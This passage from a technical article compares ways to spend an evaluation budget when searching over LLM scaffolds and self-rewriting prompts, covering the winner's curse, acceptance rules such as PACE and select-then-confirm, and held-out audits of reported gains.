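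However, final selection can't replace feedback during the search. Halving after an unscored search recovered 90% of the difference between no scoring and full scoring with ShinkaEvolve, but only 41% with AdaEvolve, presumably because AdaEvolve's unguided search had produced fewer good scaffolds.

### Which tasks to share

Luo and colleagues also replayed the 24 runs with full scoring to see how well scores on 60 tasks would have ranked the same scaffolds. They looked at pairs of scaffolds whose scores on all 300 tasks differ by at most 0.03.

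| The 60 tasks | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The same informative tasks for every scaffold | 73% |
| Different informative tasks | 67% |
| The same random tasks | 65% |
| Different random tasks | 63% |

As with finalists, using the same tasks made the comparisons more reliable, especially when the tasks were informative. All these percentages are somewhat too high because the 60 tasks are among the 300 that define the correct order.

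The statistical model in step 3 accounts for scaffolds being scored on different tasks. The first ten scaffolds are scored on all tasks, while later ones are scored on tasks chosen because scaffolds often disagree on them, so their raw averages aren't comparable. When the replay used raw averages without the model, the ten scaffolds it ranked highest fell short of the true top ten by 0.0102 on average, compared with 0.0043 with the model.

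### A loop that keeps whatever scores better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a simpler kind of search. In each of 20 generations, a language model writes four new versions of its own instructions, and the loop scores them on a small set of items that it reuses in every generation. The best new version replaces the current one if it scores higher, a rule Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

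The hypotheses were written down before the main runs. The study covered four settings, drawn from two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each setting tested nine combinations of acceptance rule and number of items, with eight runs of each. True accuracy was measured on another 600 items that the loop never used.

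The final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Using 256 items also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model gained 24.2 points instead of 13.7 and the larger model gained 20.4 instead of 14.0. On GSM8K there was no clear difference, and on Banking77 greedy acceptance gained essentially nothing with any number of items.

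Most rewrites were harmful. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. Reusing the same set for scoring already makes acceptance stricter, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score and later versions have to beat it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. A stricter acceptance rule may therefore not help, even though most rewrites are harmful.

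Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 50% and a new one 60%. If the current one scored 8 out of 16, the new one has a 72% chance of scoring higher. If the current one was lucky and scored 10, that chance falls to 33%. This assumes that the new instruction doesn't benefit from the same luck. If both do well on the same items for the same reason, the chance falls less.

Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with lock-in but didn't isolate its effect. In a small experiment with three runs per version, they drew new items in every generation, which removes the lucky score. The loop then accepted twice as many changes but gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused items. Reusing items may have protected the loop from some harmful rewrites, but the experiment is too small to settle this.

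### Stricter tests at every step

One of the stricter rules, select-then-confirm, chose the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, runs using this rule ended an average of 1.6 points below runs using greedy acceptance (standard error 1.2, 32 pairs of runs). The difference could be chance, but there was no sign of an overall benefit, and with the larger model on TREC the rule was 6.4 points worse.

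Eight items are too few to confirm most improvements. Suppose a rewrite fixes 15% of the answers and breaks 5%, a net gain of 10 points. With 16 test items, it outscores the original 74% of the time, but with eight, only 58%. Select-then-confirm therefore rejects many good rewrites, and each rejection leaves the next generation with a worse starting point.

Two other rules did no better. A Bayesian rule, which used earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below greedy acceptance with 16 items. A conventional significance test at the 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy acceptance on TREC, because it rejected nearly every rewrite.

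*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) reports much better results for a strict rule. PACE compares a new version with the current one on the same tasks and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the current one does. PACE accepts the new version when the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run with 100 candidates that are no better could still accept up to five on average.

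Shawn tested PACE with 40 selection items on small Qwen2.5 models. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a very large gain. Greedy acceptance found this gain, but 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate items. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, where no large gain was available, greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points, while PACE changed almost nothing.

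PACE was tested on an easier problem than the rules in Hu and Tang's loops, because there was either one huge improvement to find or none. When Shawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, greedy acceptance achieved all of it and PACE achieved 14 points. PACE accepts a change only after at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare with 16 items. Hu and Tang's main runs didn't reproduce the clear loss of accuracy under greedy acceptance.

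A strict rule can still be the better choice for a single decision. When Hu and Tang replayed individual decisions on 16 fresh items, greedy decisions lowered accuracy by 0.47 points on average, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better. That advantage disappeared in complete runs, where the loop reuses its items and each decision affects later proposals.

### Why the two experiments agree

EvalAlloc adds trials after the search, while select-then-confirm divides a fixed set of items within every step of it.

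| | EvalAlloc's final stage | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Once, after the search | In every generation |
| What it compares | All working candidates | The best new version and the current one |
| Tasks behind the decision | 300 for each of the last eight | 8 to choose and 8 to confirm, out of 16 |
| Effect on later proposals | None | A rejected rewrite can't be the next starting point |

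A mistake in EvalAlloc's final stage loses at most the difference in quality between two finished programs, whereas a mistake inside the loop also changes what the search tries next. Hu and Tang didn't test a final stage that reconsiders all the candidates, so their result isn't evidence against one.

Their study of two prompt optimizers suggests that such a stage could help. GEPA repeatedly uses a language model to examine failures and rewrite a program's instructions. It returns the version with the highest score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. Each run in the next table had a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and gains are in percentage points.

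| Task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 items on TREC, GEPA returned a program whose held-out accuracy was 4.9 points below that of the best program it had found. With 256 items, the gap was only 0.2 points. Part of the 4.9-point gap is luck, because the best program is the one with the highest of about a dozen held-out scores, but a final comparison on more items could probably have recovered some of it.

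EvalAlloc's final stage reuses the search tasks, so it reduces errors from sparse scoring but can't correct for a scaffold that happens to suit those 300 tasks. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a stricter design for AI research agents, in which the search uses none of the data for the final choice.

### Many rough scores or a few accurate ones

GEPA's held-out gains hardly depended on the size of the validation set because a smaller set let it try more programs. On TREC, with a budget of 2,250 scored answers, GEPA collected about 91 programs using 16 validation items and nine using 256, for held-out gains of 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. The smaller set also required far more calls to the model that writes the instructions, so the total compute wasn't equal.

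MIPROv2, the other optimizer, writes a fixed list of instructions and then searches among them. It ran 24 trials whether the set had 16 or 256 items, so the larger set required 16 times as many evaluations. On TREC, the larger set raised the held-out gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On Banking77, neither set produced a real improvement. With 16 items, MIPROv2 returned programs that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores had risen by 5 points.

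A formula shows when more candidates are worth more than more accurate scores. Suppose K candidates have true means with standard deviation s, and each has n trials, giving its average a standard error of e. The top scorer's true mean then exceeds the field average by

G = c_K × s² / √(s² + e²)

on average, where c_K is the expected maximum from the earlier table. Hu and Tang derive the same expression for the rewrites in one generation.

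There are two ways to spend a few more trials:

- **One more candidate** costs n trials and raises G by the fraction (c_{K+1} − c_K)/c_K.
- **One more trial for every candidate** costs K trials and raises G by a fraction of about L/(2n), where L = e²/(s² + e²) is the share of a candidate's lead that is luck.

Dividing each gain by its cost shows that another candidate is worth more when

L < 2K × (c_{K+1} − c_K)/c_K.

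| Candidates so far | 4 | 16 | 80 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing is worth more if luck exceeds | never | 51% | 30% | 18% |

With only four candidates, adding another is always better than more testing, even if the scores are very noisy. With 80, more testing is better once luck makes up over 30% of a lead. If generating a candidate uses as much of the budget as scoring it, these limits halve.

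The formula may also explain why GEPA's results were so similar. Suppose the true means have a standard deviation of 7 points, typical of Hu and Tang's TREC rewrites, and the noise on a single item is 28 points. Then G is about 12 points for 91 candidates with 16 items each, and 10 points for nine candidates with 256 items each. This comparison is only rough because GEPA's programs build on one another.

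### When the final stage is worth more than further search

As with pruning, extra tests are more useful when only the leaders get them. Suppose 80 programs have true means with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Each has had 60 trials that score 0 or 1, and the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 50 points. On average, luck makes up 82% of a lead, and the top scorer's true mean is 3.1 points above the field average. The tester has another 1,200 trials.

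| Use of 1,200 trials | Winner's true lead over the field average |
|---|---|
| Stop here and save them | 3.1 points |
| Find 20 more programs and test each 60 times | 3.2 points |
| Give all 80 programs 15 more trials each | 3.4 points |
| Give the top eight 150 new trials each | 4.4 points |

The final comparison adds 1.3 points and the extra search only 0.1. This calculation assumes that new programs are no better on average than old ones, although a search is meant to use earlier results to propose better ones. The tester should therefore continue the search if the next 20 proposals are likely to improve the chosen program by more than 1.3 points, and otherwise start the final comparison. The final comparison can correct little if the search has already measured every program accurately. Luo and colleagues found that halving added little after full scoring.

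In practice, the largest improvements tend to come early. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) reports this for searches in which language models write programs, and Luo and colleagues saw the same in their runs. The pattern was most extreme in Hu and Tang's loops with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. When the loops started from a one-sentence instruction, the first generation produced 90% to 112% of the final gain, so the other 19 generations added nothing on average. With the older Qwen2.5 models on TREC, the first generation produced only 38% to 54%, so stopping there would have lost roughly half of the final gain.

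*EvoAlloc* (2026) changes how it allocates evaluations as the search goes on. Early results are hard to predict, so it first gives most proposals a partial evaluation. Later, it discards most proposals without testing them and uses the evaluations saved to search further.

No fixed split suits every case. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search strategies on five tasks, varying the number of independent runs and the length of each run. The best balance between the two changed with the strategy, the task and the total budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40.

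A very simple search sometimes leaves enough of the budget for better selection. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked a language model for 50 independent scaffolds for competition mathematics. When they retested the winners ten times, the best of these did about as well as those from ShinkaEvolve. But the winners of both searches did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, because the original scores were too noisy to identify good scaffolds.

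Gideoni and colleagues then retested the top 20% of the scaffolds from the simple search, at roughly half the estimated cost of testing every scaffold more thoroughly. This found a better scaffold, which performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. They also changed the criterion for choosing the winner, so the extra tests may not account for all of the improvement.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger case for selection in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On a set of computer tasks, they compared rewriting an agent's scaffold with making five independent attempts at each task and letting the model choose one. Choosing among five attempts succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the rewritten scaffolds and 68.2% for the original. In long games, however, rewriting the scaffold for a particular game beat repeated attempts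 with a fixed scaffold by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another, so search can be worthwhile when the agent has much to learn about a new environment.

### Keeping some trials to measure the gain

Hu and Tang also tested how well a few unused items measure a loop's gain. They scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items. This audit takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

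| Selection items | Loop's own report: average bias | Loop's own report: typical error | 64-item audit: average bias | 64-item audit: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

The figures are in percentage points, and the typical error is the root mean square error. The audit removed the average bias, but a single audit can still be off by about 6 points. That is as large as the average gain of the loops with 16 items. With 256 selection items, the loop's own report was slightly biased but closer to the truth than the audit. Measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred audit items.

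Shrinking each measured lead, as in the formula for the winner's curse, requires no extra trials. With 16 items it reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7, because the correction was too large on TREC and too small on the other tasks.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate reporting method called SIREN. It takes the shortlist from a finished search and repeatedly divides a separate set of items in two. SIREN uses one half to assign weights to the candidates and the other to score the weighted mixture, then averages the results over all the divisions. In tests on mathematics and law questions, the winner's own score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it.

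That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses the same weighting as SIREN. The weights hardly distinguish good candidates from bad ones, because a program that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's plain average, and the winner's score looks overstated partly because the winner really is better than that average. A tester who will use only the winning program learns more by scoring that program on unused items.
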